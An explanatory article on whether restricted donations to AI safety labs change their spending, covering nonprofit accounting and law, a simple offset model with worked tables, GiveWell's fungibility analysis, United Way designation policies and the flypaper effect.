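# Do earmarked donations steer what AI safety organizations do?

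## What a restricted gift requires of an organization

An earmarked gift, which lawyers and accountants call a restricted gift, is a donation that the recipient must spend on a purpose the donor names. The recipient can spend an unrestricted gift, or general support, on any part of its mission. The distinction matters in AI safety, the field of research and policy work aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, because many organizations there pursue several lines of work and donors disagree about which ones deserve money. For example, one donor may favor interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, while another may favor agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose. Both are alignment agendas, or research programs for making AI systems do what people intend. A donor who likes one agenda but doubts the rest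 of an organization's work can restrict a gift to that agenda.

That instruction might not change anything. Suppose a lab splits $4 million of its own money evenly between interpretability and agent foundations. A donor then gives it $1 million for interpretability. The lab spends the gift on interpretability salaries and keeps the payroll records to prove it, but it also moves $1 million of its own money from interpretability to agent foundations. That year it spends $2 million on interpretability, the same as it would have without the donor, and $3 million on agent foundations.

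The lab has broken no promise, because the restriction covers only where that gift goes. An organization can honor a restriction without changing the program's total budget. The *target* is the program that the donor names, and the *flexible pool* is the money that the lab can move between programs. An *offset* occurs when the lab moves some of that pool away from the target because an earmarked gift has arrived there.

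### Four kinds of money, and where they appear in the accounts

US accounting rules, set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), classify a nonprofit's money by whether a donor has restricted it. FASB's *Presentation of Financial Statements of Not-for-Profit Entities* (2016) defines a donor-imposed restriction as a stipulated use more specific than the broad limits that come from the organization's nature, the environment it works in and the purposes in its founding documents. So a $1 million gift to an AI safety lab "for AI safety" is probably unrestricted, while the same gift "for the interpretability team" is restricted. A donor can also restrict when the money is used, for example by barring the lab from spending it until next year.

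Whether a gift is restricted depends on the donor's words. Martino (2026), in *From Donor Intent to Donor Trust*, an auditor's guide for nonprofits, lists grant agreements, letters, online giving forms and even notes written on a check as places where a restriction can appear. Organizations can also restrict their own income unintentionally, by promising in a fundraising appeal to spend donations on a particular program. For example, a lab that asks the public to help it hire two interpretability researchers may have to hire them.

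Board-designated money looks like a restricted gift from outside but is legally quite different. The organization's own board sets aside unrestricted money for some purpose, and it can later change its mind. Taft's *Honoring Donor's Intent*, a law firm guide, makes this point about endowments that a board creates for itself, which the board can freely release. So if a lab announces that it has reserved $1 million of its unrestricted money for interpretability, that is a plan, perhaps a sincere one, but no donor holds the lab to it.

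A condition determines whether the organization gets the money at all. According to *Conditions on contributions*, by the accounting firm PwC, a condition must include both a barrier that the recipient has to overcome and a right for the donor to take back or withhold the money if the recipient fails. For example, a foundation might promise an opera company $100,000 if the company raises $100,000 elsewhere by the end of its fiscal year. Similarly, a donor could promise a lab $1 million if it hires an interpretability team. A gift can be both conditional and restricted, as it would be if the donor also required the lab to spend the $1 million on that team.

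On the balance sheet, these four kinds of money become two classes of net assets and a liability. For fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2017, FASB replaced its three older classes (unrestricted, temporarily restricted and permanently restricted) with net assets *with* and *without* donor restrictions. Form 990, the public annual return that most larger US charities file, follows the same split. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), money without donor restrictions goes on line 27 and money with them on line 28. Board-designated money stays on line 27, although FASB requires organizations to disclose the amounts and purposes of these designations in the notes to their financial statements. Conditional money appears in neither class until the recipient meets the condition. If the foundation pays the opera company $50,000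 before the company meets the condition, the company records the money as a refundable advance, which is a liability.

Those two lines record what the organization still holds at the end of the year, while the income statement records the spending. In that statement, Propel Nonprofits' *Managing Restricted Funds* (2024) recommends two columns, one for each class. The lab in the example would enter its $1 million in the "with donor restrictions" column when the gift arrived. After paying the researchers, it would transfer the $1 million to the other column on a line called "release from restrictions."

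The lab releases the restriction by incurring an expense that fits the gift's purpose, even if the expense isn't new. Under the accounting rule quoted in PwC's *Donor-imposed restrictions*, a qualifying expense fulfills the restriction dollar for dollar, unless the expense is directly attributable to another specific outside source of revenue. That exception stops the lab from counting a salary that a government grant already reimburses, but not the salary of a researcher who has worked there for five years and whom it would have paid anyway.

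*How should donor restricted funds be recorded?*, a bookkeeping instruction from the university SJU, directs departments to charge every expense to the general operating fund first. Each month, a department lists the expenses that match its restricted gifts, and the operating fund gets a credit for that amount. The university thus spends flexible money first and reimburses it from the restricted gift. How to use the reimbursed money is a separate decision that the instruction doesn't address. The department might spend it on more of the same work or on something else.

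An organization also need not report restricted cash separately from other cash if both are available for current use, because under the rule in PwC's *Presentation of assets*, restrictions generally apply to net assets and not to specific assets. If a donor asks the lab in the example to show "where my dollars went," it can match the gift perfectly to expenses in its books, but its accounts cannot show how much it would have spent on interpretability without the gift.

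### What the law binds

An organization that accepts a restricted gift has to comply with the restriction. Inside Philanthropy's *What Nonprofits Need to Know When Deciding Whether to Accept Restricted Donations*, written by three California lawyers, says this duty begins at acceptance and warns that organizations that fail to comply may face regulators, lawsuits and lost trust. Taft calls restrictions "binding, legal prohibitions" on any other use of the gift.

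But the duty applies only to the restricted gift. The main statute here is the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (NCCUSL, 2006), a model law for charities that a national body of state-appointed lawyers drafted. It refers to restrictions "contained in a gift instrument" on the management, investment or purpose of a fund, and its drafters' comments require a charity that wants to change restrictions to treat each fund individually. These rules don't determine what the charity does with the rest of its budget. A donor could try to write a promise about that money into the agreement, but ordinary wording like "for the interpretability program" doesn't contain one.

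In *Demystifying Endowments* (2009), the Cornell economist Ronald Ehrenberg imagines a donor who endows undergraduate financial aid at a college that already plans to spend more on aid than all its aid endowments provide. The restriction is legally binding but changes nothing, because the college would have spent the money on aid anyway. The same is true of an endowed chair in a discipline where the university would have employed at least one professor regardless. But if the donor pays for a professor to study a particular issue that the university would otherwise have given low priority, the restriction constrains the university "both legally and in practice." Ehrenberg doesn't say how common each case is, but his examples show that an earmark's effect depends on what the organization would have done with the money if it had been free to choose.

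Traditionally, the state attorney general can sue to enforce a gift restriction and the donor cannot, but that rule has been eroding. In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), the New York Appellate Division let a donor's estate sue. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Enforcement of Charitable Gift Restrictions*, R. Brinkley Smithers had given $10 million for an alcohol rehabilitation center, and after his death the hospital decided to move the center and sell the original property at a profit. The court saw a need for "co-existent standing" for the attorney general and the donor.

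Some states have since passed laws that let donors sue. Montana became the fifth in April 2025, after Iowa, Kansas, Georgia and Kentucky, according to Faegre Drinker's *Montana Allows Donor Standing for Endowment Violations*. These laws cover endowments, which are funds the recipient cannot spend all at once, so they would probably not help someone who gave a lab $1 million for this year's salaries. A similar Florida proposal would let donors sue 90 days after notifying the charity of a breach, but would not let the court order the charity to return the money, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026).

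McLaughlin (2025), in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century*, finds that the law as a whole is increasingly incoherent, with the same gift falling under different rules for arbitrary reasons, though the trend favors donors. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI is a prominent dispute over what early donations obliged an AI organization to do. Even with clear standing and a sympathetic attorney general, the donor to the lab in the example would have little to complain about in court, because the $1 million did go to interpretability.

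Restrictions can also end. Forty-nine states have adopted the uniform act, by the Florida Senate's count, and it provides these routes:

- The donor can consent in writing. The money must still serve a charitable purpose of the same institution, so the donor cannot use a release to redirect it to another charity.
- A court can change how the institution manages or invests the fund if, for example, the original terms have become impracticable or wasteful. Lawyers call this deviation.
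- A court can change the purpose itself if that purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. This is the old doctrine of *cy pres*, and the new use has to be consistent with the charitable purposes in the gift instrument.
- The institution can act without a court if the purpose has failed in one of those ways and the fund is both small and old. The uniform text sets the limits at under $25,000 and over 20 years, and the institution must give the attorney general 60 days' notice.

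States set different limits for the last route. California allows up to $100,000, and the New Hampshire General Court's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* requires 25 years. Few AI safety organizations are old enough for this route to matter. Their realistic route is the first one, talking to a living donor. A lab that has lost its interpretability team, or thinks the agenda is no longer worth pursuing, can ask to use the money elsewhere. If the donor refuses, a change of scientific opinion may not persuade a judge that the purpose has become impracticable or wasteful.

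### Measuring what the earmark did

Two numbers separate a restriction that changed the budget from one that didn't. *Pass-through* is the rise in total spending on the target per earmarked dollar, compared with no gift. The *steering effect* is the pass-through of an earmarked dollar minus the pass-through of the same dollar given unrestricted. If *T* stands for total spending on the target and *G* for the size of the gift, then:

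- pass-through = (*T* with the earmarked gift − *T* with no gift) ÷ *G*
- steering effect = (*T* with the earmarked gift − *T* with the same gift unrestricted) ÷ *G*

The steering effect on the lab depends on what it would have done with an unrestricted $1 million. Suppose it would have split the money evenly, as it does with the rest of its budget.

| What happens | Interpretability | Agent foundations | Pass-through | Steering effect |
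|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | $2.0m | $2.0m | – | – |
| $1m unrestricted, split evenly | $2.5m | $2.5m | 0.5 | – |
| $1m earmarked, lab moves nothing | $3.0m | $2.0m | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| $1m earmarked, lab moves $0.5m away | $2.5m | $2.5m | 0.5 | 0 |
| $1m earmarked, lab moves $1m away | $2.0m | $3.0m | 0 | −0.5 |

The fourth row is the one that misleads people. Interpretability spending rises by half a million dollars, and a donor who compares that with no gift at all will feel that the earmark half worked. Yet the lab would have spent the same amount on interpretability if the donor had attached no instruction. The gift did something and the earmark did nothing. (Economists have a formal model of when an organization should be expected to end up exactly there.)

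The right comparison for an earmarked gift is therefore the same gift without the earmark. A donor who has already chosen the lab only has to decide whether to earmark the gift, and the steering effect measures what the earmark adds. Pass-through measures how much more interpretability work the money buys at this lab, which matters when the donor is still choosing between this lab and another recipient.

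The last row is the opening example. Its steering effect depends on what the lab would have done with an unrestricted gift, which the lab's books don't show. Under the even-split assumption, the earmark did harm from the donor's point of view, because an unrestricted gift would have added $500,000 to interpretability. But if the lab thought interpretability was already fully funded and would have put any unrestricted money into agent foundations, an unrestricted $1 million would also have left interpretability at $2 million, and the steering effect is zero.

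Other funders can react to the gift, as well as the lab. Suppose a foundation covers part of the lab's interpretability work and, when it hears about the $1 million, cuts its next grant for that work by $400,000. Even if the lab moves no money of its own, pass-through is only 0.6. If the lab also shifts $300,000 away from that work, pass-through falls to 0.3. Donors call both kinds of displacement *funging*, from "fungibility," whether the organization or another funder withdraws the money.

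The two kinds differ in where the displaced money ends up. Money that the lab moves stays in the lab and goes to a program the donor chose not to fund. The foundation's $400,000 leaves the lab and may go to interpretability research elsewhere, which the donor might not mind, or to something unrelated to AI. A promise from the lab about its own budget would not affect where the foundation's money goes.

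## The case that organizations offset earmarked gifts

An organization that has already divided its money the way it thinks best has a reason to offset an earmarked gift. If some of its flexible money already goes to the purpose the donor chose, it can do this by moving that money elsewhere. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, made an early version of this argument in a 2009 blog post, *“Room for more funding” continued*.

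### A charity short of surgeons

GiveWell's example was Smile Train, which pays for doctors in developing countries to repair cleft lips and palates. GiveWell believed that Smile Train had more money for this work than suitable doctors could use. If a donor restricted a gift to surgery, Smile Train might refuse it, but GiveWell thought the charity would more likely accept it, assign it to surgery and move the same amount of unrestricted money to its other activities, such as research and free information about clefts. The donor's dollars would pay for operations, but the number of operations would stay the same and spending on the other activities would grow. GiveWell compared this to asking a charity not to spend your gift on overhead when it can cover the overhead with other people's gifts.

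The argument doesn't depend on a problem as unusual as a shortage of surgeons. In its later guidance on "room for more funding," its term for what a charity would do with additional donations, GiveWell wrote that a charity can often offset a restricted gift if it can't or doesn't want to expand the program.

The 2009 post gave two conditions for a restriction to work. The program must have no unrestricted money for the gift to replace, and it must be able to use more money productively.

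GiveWell immediately loosened the first condition, because the effect of a gift depends on whether it is larger than the unrestricted money already in the program. If a program has $300,000 of unrestricted money and a donor earmarks $100,000 for it, the charity can take out $100,000 and leave the program's budget unchanged. If the donor earmarks $500,000, the charity can take out at most $300,000, so the budget has to rise by at least $200,000. Larger gifts are therefore more likely to change what an organization does. This is also why GiveWell, in its later guidance, describes the problem as mostly affecting individual donors. A major foundation can give enough at once to make its money conditional on a specific project.

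To estimate how far charities could offset earmarked gifts, GiveWell examined the audited accounts of major international charities, mostly from 2008. It subtracted fundraising and administrative costs from each charity's unrestricted revenue and found that most of the large ones had a sizable amount left over. They therefore had the means to offset, though GiveWell conceded that some of their programs might still run almost entirely on restricted gifts. GiveWell concluded that restrictions rarely change anything at a multi-program charity, but called this a guess.

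The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that many charities wouldn't bother to reshuffle their money. One reply was that few charities disclose what they spend on each activity and donors hardly ever ask, so a charity gets nearly all the fundraising benefit of a popular program by spending just enough on it to advertise it credibly. GiveWell's later guidance cites the Children's Hunger Fund, which ran a campaign built on the message "Skip something. Feed a child," even though its communications director described its food program as "a small portion of what we do." This example doesn't prove that the charity offset anyone's gift, but it makes it easier to believe that a charity could.

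The argument also depends on who controls the flexible money. GiveWell gave three examples:

- The Stop Tuberculosis Partnership collected donations through the UN Foundation and asked donors to earmark them. GiveWell saw the UN Foundation as a conduit with no discretion over the partnership's budget, so this earmark amounted to an unrestricted gift to the partnership.
- A donor to the aid organization CARE might earmark a gift for one country. GiveWell expected that gift to join a pool that CARE's central office allocates.
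- A cancer research program inside a university probably falls in between, since it largely raises its own money.

The legal entity named on the check can therefore be a poor guide to whether an earmark will work. An earmark for a team that raises and controls its own budget may work even if the team belongs to a large institution, because the institution gives the team little money that it could withdraw.

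### How much money an organization can move

In a simple model, an organization has a total budget *C* and spends a share *f* of it on the target, so the target starts with *fC*. Of that amount, *U* is flexible money and the rest comes from earlier restricted gifts. A donor then gives *G*, earmarked for the target.

If the organization wants the target to keep the same share of its larger budget, it has to move (1 − *f*)*G* elsewhere. (It doesn't move the whole gift, because the target would have received the fraction *f* of any new money.) It might want to undo only part of the donor's choice, so multiply that amount by *k*, its willingness to offset, which runs from 0 if it moves nothing to 1 if it restores the old shares. It also can't move more than *U*. The displaced money *F* and total spending on the target *T* are then:

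- *F* = min(*U*, *k*(1 − *f*)*G*)
- *T* = *fC* + *G* − *F*

Suppose a lab spends $3 million of its $10 million budget, or 30 percent, on interpretability. Half of that $3 million is flexible, so *U* is $1.5 million, and the lab is fully willing to offset, so *k* is 1. A donor then earmarks $1 million for interpretability. The lab wants to move $700,000 out of interpretability to keep its share at 30 percent, and it has enough flexible money to do so. Interpretability ends up with $3.3 million of the new $11 million budget, the same amount it would have received if the gift had been unrestricted.

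Now suppose the donor earmarks $4 million. The lab would like to move $2.8 million out of interpretability but can move only $1.5 million, so interpretability gets $5.5 million, compared with $4.2 million if the gift had been unrestricted.

| Gift | Displaced | Interpretability | Everything else | Pass-through | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $3.0m | $7.0m | – | – |
| $1m unrestricted | – | $3.3m | $7.7m | 0.30 | – |
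| $1m earmarked, *k* = 1 | $0.7m | $3.3m | $7.7m | 0.30 | 0 |
| $1m earmarked, *k* = 0.3 | $0.21m | $3.79m | $7.21m | 0.79 | +0.49 |
| $4m unrestricted | – | $4.2m | $9.8m | 0.30 | – |
| $4m earmarked, *k* = 1 | $1.5m | $5.5m | $8.5m | 0.625 | +0.325 |

With *k* = 1, the earmark begins to bind when the lab runs out of flexible money to move, at *G* = *U*/(1 − *f*), or about $2.14 million here. Each earmarked dollar adds 30 cents to interpretability below that point and a full dollar above it, whether the money comes from one donor or forty. A person who earmarks $5,000 after others have earmarked $3 million adds the full $5,000 to interpretability, while the same gift on its own would have done no more than an unrestricted one.

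The model's result depends heavily on *k*. As long as the lab has flexible money to spare, the steering effect is (1 − *k*)(1 − *f*). If *k* is 0.3, the lab moves only $210,000 in response to the $1 million gift. Interpretability then gets $3.79 million, nearly half a million more than it would have gotten from an unrestricted gift. Large flexible reserves show that a lab could offset a gift, but *k* can't be inferred from them.

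In principle, *k* could be negative. Another commenter on GiveWell's post, Stephen Weinstein, imagined a charity that splits its unrestricted money in proportion to its restricted gifts. If programs A and B had each received $200 in restricted gifts, each would get half of the unrestricted money. Another $100 earmarked for A would raise its share of the unrestricted money to 60 percent. The only person who replied had never seen such a policy in practice.

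### Constant shares and programs that are full

The lab with *k* = 1 keeps interpretability at a constant share of its budget, so pass-through equals *f*, or 0.3. Smile Train, as GiveWell described it, wants to spend no more on surgery however much money it has, so pass-through is zero. In both cases, the steering effect is zero as long as the organization has enough flexible money to offset the gift.

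The threshold would also be lower if the lab's interpretability program were full. The lab would move out a dollar for every dollar that came in, so it would exhaust its $1.5 million after a $1.5 million gift, compared with $2.14 million under constant shares. A larger gift could force the interpretability budget up, but the program would still be full, and the extra money would go unspent or pay for something of little use. This is why GiveWell needs its second condition.

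Most organizations probably fit neither the full-program case nor the constant-shares case exactly. A lab that spends 30 percent of its budget on interpretability might plan to put 60 percent of any new money there, perhaps because it has just found two good candidates. If it has enough flexible money, each dollar it receives, earmarked for interpretability or unrestricted, would raise its interpretability spending by 60 cents. A donor can therefore better predict pass-through by asking what the lab would do with its next dollar than by looking at last year's budget shares, which can be misleading.

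Economists derive these cases from what the organization values. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (Jaag 2026) models a public authority that divides a budget among services with diminishing returns. A donor gives money for one service, but less than the authority already spends there. If the authority is free to respond, it treats the gift as an addition to the whole budget and spreads it until the last dollar does equal good in every service. How much stays in the target service depends on how quickly returns diminish there compared with elsewhere. Most of the gift stays if they diminish slowly, but almost none does if they fall sharply, as they do when a charity has run out of surgeons. Constant shares are the special case in which the benefit from each service grows with the logarithm of spending.

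Jaag also considers a remedy in which the authority promises not to cut its own spending on the target. That protects the targeted service but leaves less for other services. Suppose a city with logarithmic benefits spends $4 million on libraries, $4 million on parks and $2 million on everything else. One donor gives $2 million for libraries and another gives $500,000 for parks. If the city were free to offset the gifts, it would spend $5 million on libraries, $5 million on parks and $2.5 million on the rest. If it must instead preserve its own $4 million for each, libraries get $6 million and parks get $4.5 million. The parks donor's gift now passes through in full, but parks get $500,000 less than they would have without the promises, because they no longer share in the library gift. The same could happen to two donors who favor different agendas at the same lab.

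How much a donor loses from displacement depends on how much they value the organization's other work. In the $1 million case with *k* = 1, 70 percent of the gift ends up outside interpretability. A donor who thinks the lab's other work is worthless gets 30 percent of the value they hoped for. If they think it is half as good per dollar as interpretability, they get 65 percent. Donors who earmark because they distrust the rest of the organization lose the most from an offset.

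### Donors who see the offset coming

In the cases so far, donors give without anticipating how the organization will respond. Bilodeau (1992), in *Voluntary Contributions to United Charities*, considers what happens when they do anticipate it. His example is the United Way, a network of local organizations that collect donations, many of them through workplaces, and divide the money among charities. Bilodeau starts by asking why people who can give directly to any charity would give to an institution that may divide their money differently than they would.

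Bilodeau's answer depends on who decides last. Suppose a united fund has $10 million and wants 60 percent of all donations to go to a food bank and 40 percent to a shelter. A donor who prefers the shelter gives it $1 million directly. The fund sees this before making its own grants and now wants the shelter to have 40 percent of $11 million, or $4.4 million, so it grants the shelter only $3.4 million. The shelter would also have ended up with $4.4 million if the donor had given the $1 million to the fund, so the donor gains nothing by giving directly.

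Bilodeau shows that everyone giving only to the fund can be a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing their choice at any stage, given how the others would then respond. The result requires the fund to act last and to have enough money in each charity to offset direct gifts. An organization that receives an earmarked gift is often in this position, at least from one year to the next. It may have committed this year's budget before the gift arrives, but it sets next year's budget knowing about the gift.

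But in this model, donors who can't influence how the fund divides its money may give less, and Bilodeau finds that total donations can be lower than if people had given directly. The fund's best policy is then to accept a mix of services it likes less in return for more money. For the same reason, a lab that cares about future gifts may choose a *k* below 1.

Later theory also treats the organization's decisions as central. *Rival Charities* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1997) models people who found charities because running one lets them influence which public goods get money. Donors anticipate how each charity will divide what it receives, and the charities' allocation decisions "matter in the end." *A Case for Bundling Public Goods Contributions* (Ghosh, Karaivanov and Oak, 2007) compares a common pool with separate contributions to two public goods. It finds that the pool, though it takes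 the division out of contributors' control, raises their joint welfare if they have identical preferences or very unequal incomes. However, a donor who earmarks a gift to an AI safety lab usually does so because their preferences differ from the lab's.

### Offset as written policy

Some organizations have made offset an explicit rule. Under United Way for Greater Austin's *Designation Policy* (2019), gifts that donors designate for a partner agency "fulfill existing program funding commitments", and only designated money beyond those commitments is additional. Suppose the United Way has promised a food bank $200,000. If donors designate $150,000 for it, the United Way adds $50,000, and the food bank still gets $200,000. If donors designate $250,000, the food bank gets $250,000. As with GiveWell's full program, the pass-through is zero until designations use up the flexible money. The policy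 covers gifts under $10,000, and the chief executive can approve exceptions.

United Way of Central Alabama has a similar rule and calls designated gifts the "first dollars in" of an agency's allocation. The practice is old. The Philanthropist's *In Search of Relevance* (2006), a history of how Canadian United Ways distributed their funds, describes what insiders called "first money in." Donors who insisted could designate a member agency, and the United Way then added only enough to bring the agency up to the allocation it had already decided. The designations therefore didn't change what the agency received, and the agencies with high public profiles, which had expected to gain from them, were unhappy.

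The United Way in Vancouver later agreed to pay designations on top of its allocations. A few well-known agencies then attracted most of the designated money, so the United Way negotiated smaller allocations with them and used the savings to help less popular agencies. The Philanthropist calls this replacing one "allocations deception" with another. The case suggests that dropping a formal offset rule may not end the offset if the people dividing the money still want the same result.

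Offsetting is a choice, though, and other United Ways have chosen differently. Greater Twin Cities United Way promises in its *Designation Policy* to send designated gifts to partner organizations in addition to any existing program funding. United Way of Central Iowa uses offsetting as a penalty. Its *Donor-Directed Contribution Policy* bars the agencies it funds from running mass appeals that ask people to designate gifts to them through the United Way. After a second violation, it cuts its own funding of the agency by half the value of the agency's designated gifts, so each designated dollar adds only 50 cents to the agency's funding, fees aside. After a third, it subtracts the full value, so the designated gifts add nothing.

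These rules are unusually clear evidence that institutions offset donors' choices and sometimes say so publicly. But they apply to a funder dividing money among separate charities. A lab dividing money among its own teams doesn't need to publish a rule, and its staff may care more about whether the donor feels cheated.

Earmarking also left some United Ways short of flexible money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Moving Away From Donor Designation* (1999) reports that Baltimore's United Way raised a record $39 million in its 1998–99 campaign, but donors had earmarked a third of it. The general fund shrank, and the United Way cut its support for 68 local charities by 8 percent. In San Diego, where donors earmarked more than three-quarters of the money, gifts to the equivalent fund fell from $4.4 million in 1995 to $1.8 million. The United Way of Santa Clara County kept its grants steady as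 its discretionary money dwindled, used up its reserves and nearly went bankrupt.

Much of this money went to charities outside the network, which received no United Way grant that could be cut. In Vancouver in 2000, for example, donors designated C$8.7 million for non-member agencies and only C$1.9 million for members, according to The Philanthropist. To protect its flexible pool, Cleveland's United Way required donors who wanted to support an outside charity to give at least $100 and leave at least half of their gift in the general fund. Earmarked money fell by nearly 17 percent in the first year.

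GiveWell has publicly described an offset between its own funds. In *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* (2022), GiveWell offered donors a choice between the Maximum Impact Fund, which was restricted to its top charities, and the All Grants Fund, which could support any grant that met its cost-effectiveness standard. It warned that a gift to the Maximum Impact Fund might lead it to spend more of its flexible money on other programs.

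When asked which fund did more good, a GiveWell employee replied that the split of donations between them was unlikely to constrain GiveWell's grants, because so much of its money was flexible. Much of that flexible money came from Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The employee added that if far too many donors chose the restricted fund, GiveWell might have to make top-charity grants that were only 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, below its usual bar of 10, while turning down other programs that fell short of 12. GiveWell didn't expect that to happen.

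### GiveWell's own discount for offset

After 2009, GiveWell kept recommending individual programs inside larger organizations. Two of the four top charities on its 2022 list were single programs: vitamin A supplementation at Helen Keller International and seasonal malaria prevention at Malaria Consortium. The malaria program was still a top charity in GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2025), a review of a grant to expand it in Chad. These recommendations seem odd if restrictions rarely work.

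At first GiveWell sometimes avoided the problem by recommending the whole organization. The nonprofit Evidence Action ran two programs, Deworm the World and Dispensers for Safe Water, and donors could restrict gifts to either. GiveWell's *What is the Relationship Between Evidence Action and Deworm the World Initiative?* advised them to give unrestricted money instead, because a gift for deworming would probably change which grants the staff pursued and what kind of funding they asked for. In this version of the offset, fundraisers see that deworming is well funded and spend their time on the water program. No flexible money has to move, so a donor who checked the accounts would find no transfer between the two programs.

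In its review of Sightsavers, a large charity it recommended for deworming work, GiveWell listed the charity's significant unrestricted funding as one of the major open questions.

GiveWell eventually added a row to its cost-effectiveness model to account for this problem, called "within-org fungibility." (It considers separately how its funding affects other funders.) GiveWell reduced the estimated value of a donation by 5 percent if it saw a risk that the organization would offset it, and made no reduction if it thought the organization ran only one program. It applied the 5 percent reduction to Helen Keller, Malaria Consortium, Sightsavers, Deworm the World and the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly.

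Sanjay Joshi, of the charity research group SoGive, criticized this approach in an entry to GiveWell's contest for critiques of its work. His main example was the SCI Foundation, which treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell had set SCI's discount at zero because it considered SCI a single-program organization. But SCI had also moved into other work, such as water and sanitation, and unrestricted money could make up half or more of its income. Joshi added that even if SCI still did mostly mass drug treatment, an extra donation might mainly expand whichever work was growing fastest.

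Joshi thought the right discount for SCI could be anywhere from 1 to 100 percent, and used the geometric mean of those bounds, 10 percent. This lowered SCI's estimated cost-effectiveness from 13.5 to 11.7 times that of cash transfers. For GiveDirectly, which did little except transfer cash, Joshi suggested cutting the discount from 5 percent to 1 percent. The calculation for SCI assumed that its other work had no value, so it would overstate the loss if the sanitation projects did some good. The range is also so wide that the 10 percent is hardly an estimate. Joshi argued more convincingly that the discount should depend on the organization, especially on how much of its money is unrestricted. GiveWell was using the same 5 percent for several very different charities.

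A 5 percent loss is also hard to reconcile with GiveWell's 2009 guess that a gift to a multi-program charity usually expands whatever the charity wants to expand. Joshi assumed that the $10 million lab's other work is worthless. On that assumption, a 5 percent loss on a small earmarked gift would require a *k* of about 0.07, which means the lab barely offsets at all. But if *k* is 1, the loss also falls to 5 percent once earmarked gifts reach $30 million, because the lab can't take out more than its $1.5 million.

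Size may explain much of the difference. To become a top charity under GiveWell's 2022 criteria, a program must already have received a single grant of at least $10 million through GiveWell, or several totaling at least $20 million. Restricted grants that large could easily exceed the unrestricted money the organization had been putting into the program, so it would have little left to withdraw when a small donor followed GiveWell's recommendation. The discount would also be smaller if GiveWell thought the organization's other programs were nearly as good. Neither explanation would help a donor who earmarks $50,000 for a small team that a lab funds mostly from its own unrestricted money.

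## The case that earmarked money stays where donors put it

Toby Ord objected to GiveWell's 2009 post on the grounds that managers won't always reshuffle their budgets to undo a donor's choice. He guessed that perhaps half of charities with a couple of programs would spend more on the program donors favored, even when they had enough flexible money to prevent it. Some would leave their own money where it was, and others would move too little of it to cancel the gift's effect. In the earlier model, this amounts to a guess that *k*, the willingness to offset, is often well below 1.

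Ian Turner, a commenter whose nonprofit experience was mostly in the arts, replied that organizations follow their own priorities unless a restriction forces them not to. Ord said he had no firsthand knowledge of charities that behave differently, but would have been "shocked" if there were none. The commenter who thought charities had no fundraising reason to follow earmarks bet that Ord's case was very rare when small donors give to large charities. The exception was a gift large enough to have its own project, which could easily cost the charity extra.

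Nobody in this exchange had data. But a manager might leave the money where donors put it for fairly ordinary reasons, and economists have spent decades measuring what governments do in the same position.

### Why a manager might not offset

Many organizations build each year's budget from the last one. Suppose a lab approves its budget in December and receives a $1 million gift for interpretability in March. To offset the gift, the lab would have to reopen the budget and take money from the interpretability team, which is already spending it. Adding the gift to the team's existing budget is much easier. But the lab can still offset the gift later, without cutting anything, by giving its next few new positions to agent foundations instead of interpretability.

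Earmarked money is probably more likely to stay where donors put it when it pays for new staff than when it funds a program in general, because staff are harder to move than money. If the gift pays the salaries of interpretability researchers who already work at the lab, the lab can free its own money for other work with a bookkeeping entry. If the gift pays for three new researchers, the lab can offset it only by shrinking the rest of the interpretability team, and an interpretability researcher may be of little use to a group that proves theorems about rational agents.

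The head of the interpretability team may also object if the team loses its old budget just after winning a new grant. The World Bank's *How do we know we get what we pay for*, a blog post about development aid, makes a similar point: a government, unlike a household, consists of competing interests in different sectors and regions, so it may not treat all its cash as one pot. The post cites a model by John Roemer and Joaquin Silvestre in which group decisions among people with different interests can keep money where it arrived.

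Managers may also fear angering donors. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the American Red Cross collected more than $500 million in a new Liberty Fund, then said it would keep over $200 million of it for other needs, including preparation for future attacks. Donors who thought they had given to the victims were furious, and members of Congress criticized the charity at a hearing. Its president, Bernadine Healy, resigned during the controversy. In November, the Red Cross promised the whole fund to people affected by the attacks.

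The Red Cross had announced that it would spend the earmarked donations on something else, which is much easier to notice than an offset. If it had spent the Liberty Fund on victims and moved its other disaster money elsewhere without announcing it, there might have been no hearing. Fear of a donor backlash therefore protects an earmark mainly when donors can see the whole budget.

*The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008), a review of research on government grants, describes a case in Uganda where visibility made a large difference. At first, only 15 cents of each dollar of central government school aid reached the schools, because district officials kept the rest for their own use. Reformers then publicized the allocations and gave village councils the power to monitor the spending, and 85 cents reached the schools. The officials were taking the grant money itself, so this wasn't an offset either,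 but it suggests that where money ends up can depend heavily on whether anyone is watching.

Finally, an organization may have no flexible money to move. The World Health Organization (WHO) gets most of its income from voluntary contributions, and donors earmark most of those for particular diseases, programs or countries. Member states' mandatory dues, which are flexible, have covered less than a fifth of its budget in recent years. If a program already runs entirely on earmarked money, WHO has no flexible money to withdraw from it, so another earmarked dollar raises the program's budget by a full dollar.

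Donors can thus steer WHO very effectively, though this has taken away much of the organization's freedom to set priorities. In 2022, member states agreed to work toward having dues cover half of its base budget. If they succeed, WHO will have more flexible money to offset earmarks.

### The flypaper effect

In the late 1960s, the economists James Henderson and Edward Gramlich studied how local governments respond to grants they can spend on anything. In simple theory, the source of the money shouldn't matter. Suppose a town of 1,000 similar households receives a $1 million grant. The town could use it to cut each household's taxes by $1,000, so voters should treat the grant as if each household had earned another $1,000. According to Inman, an extra dollar of personal income raises local public spending by 2 to 5 cents. The town should therefore spend $20,000 to $50,000 more on public services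 and return the rest to taxpayers.

Governments didn't behave this way. An extra dollar of grant money raised their spending by 30 cents to a dollar, so the town would spend $300,000 to $1 million more. Gramlich's colleague Arthur Okun said that "money seems to stick where it hits" and named this the *flypaper effect*.

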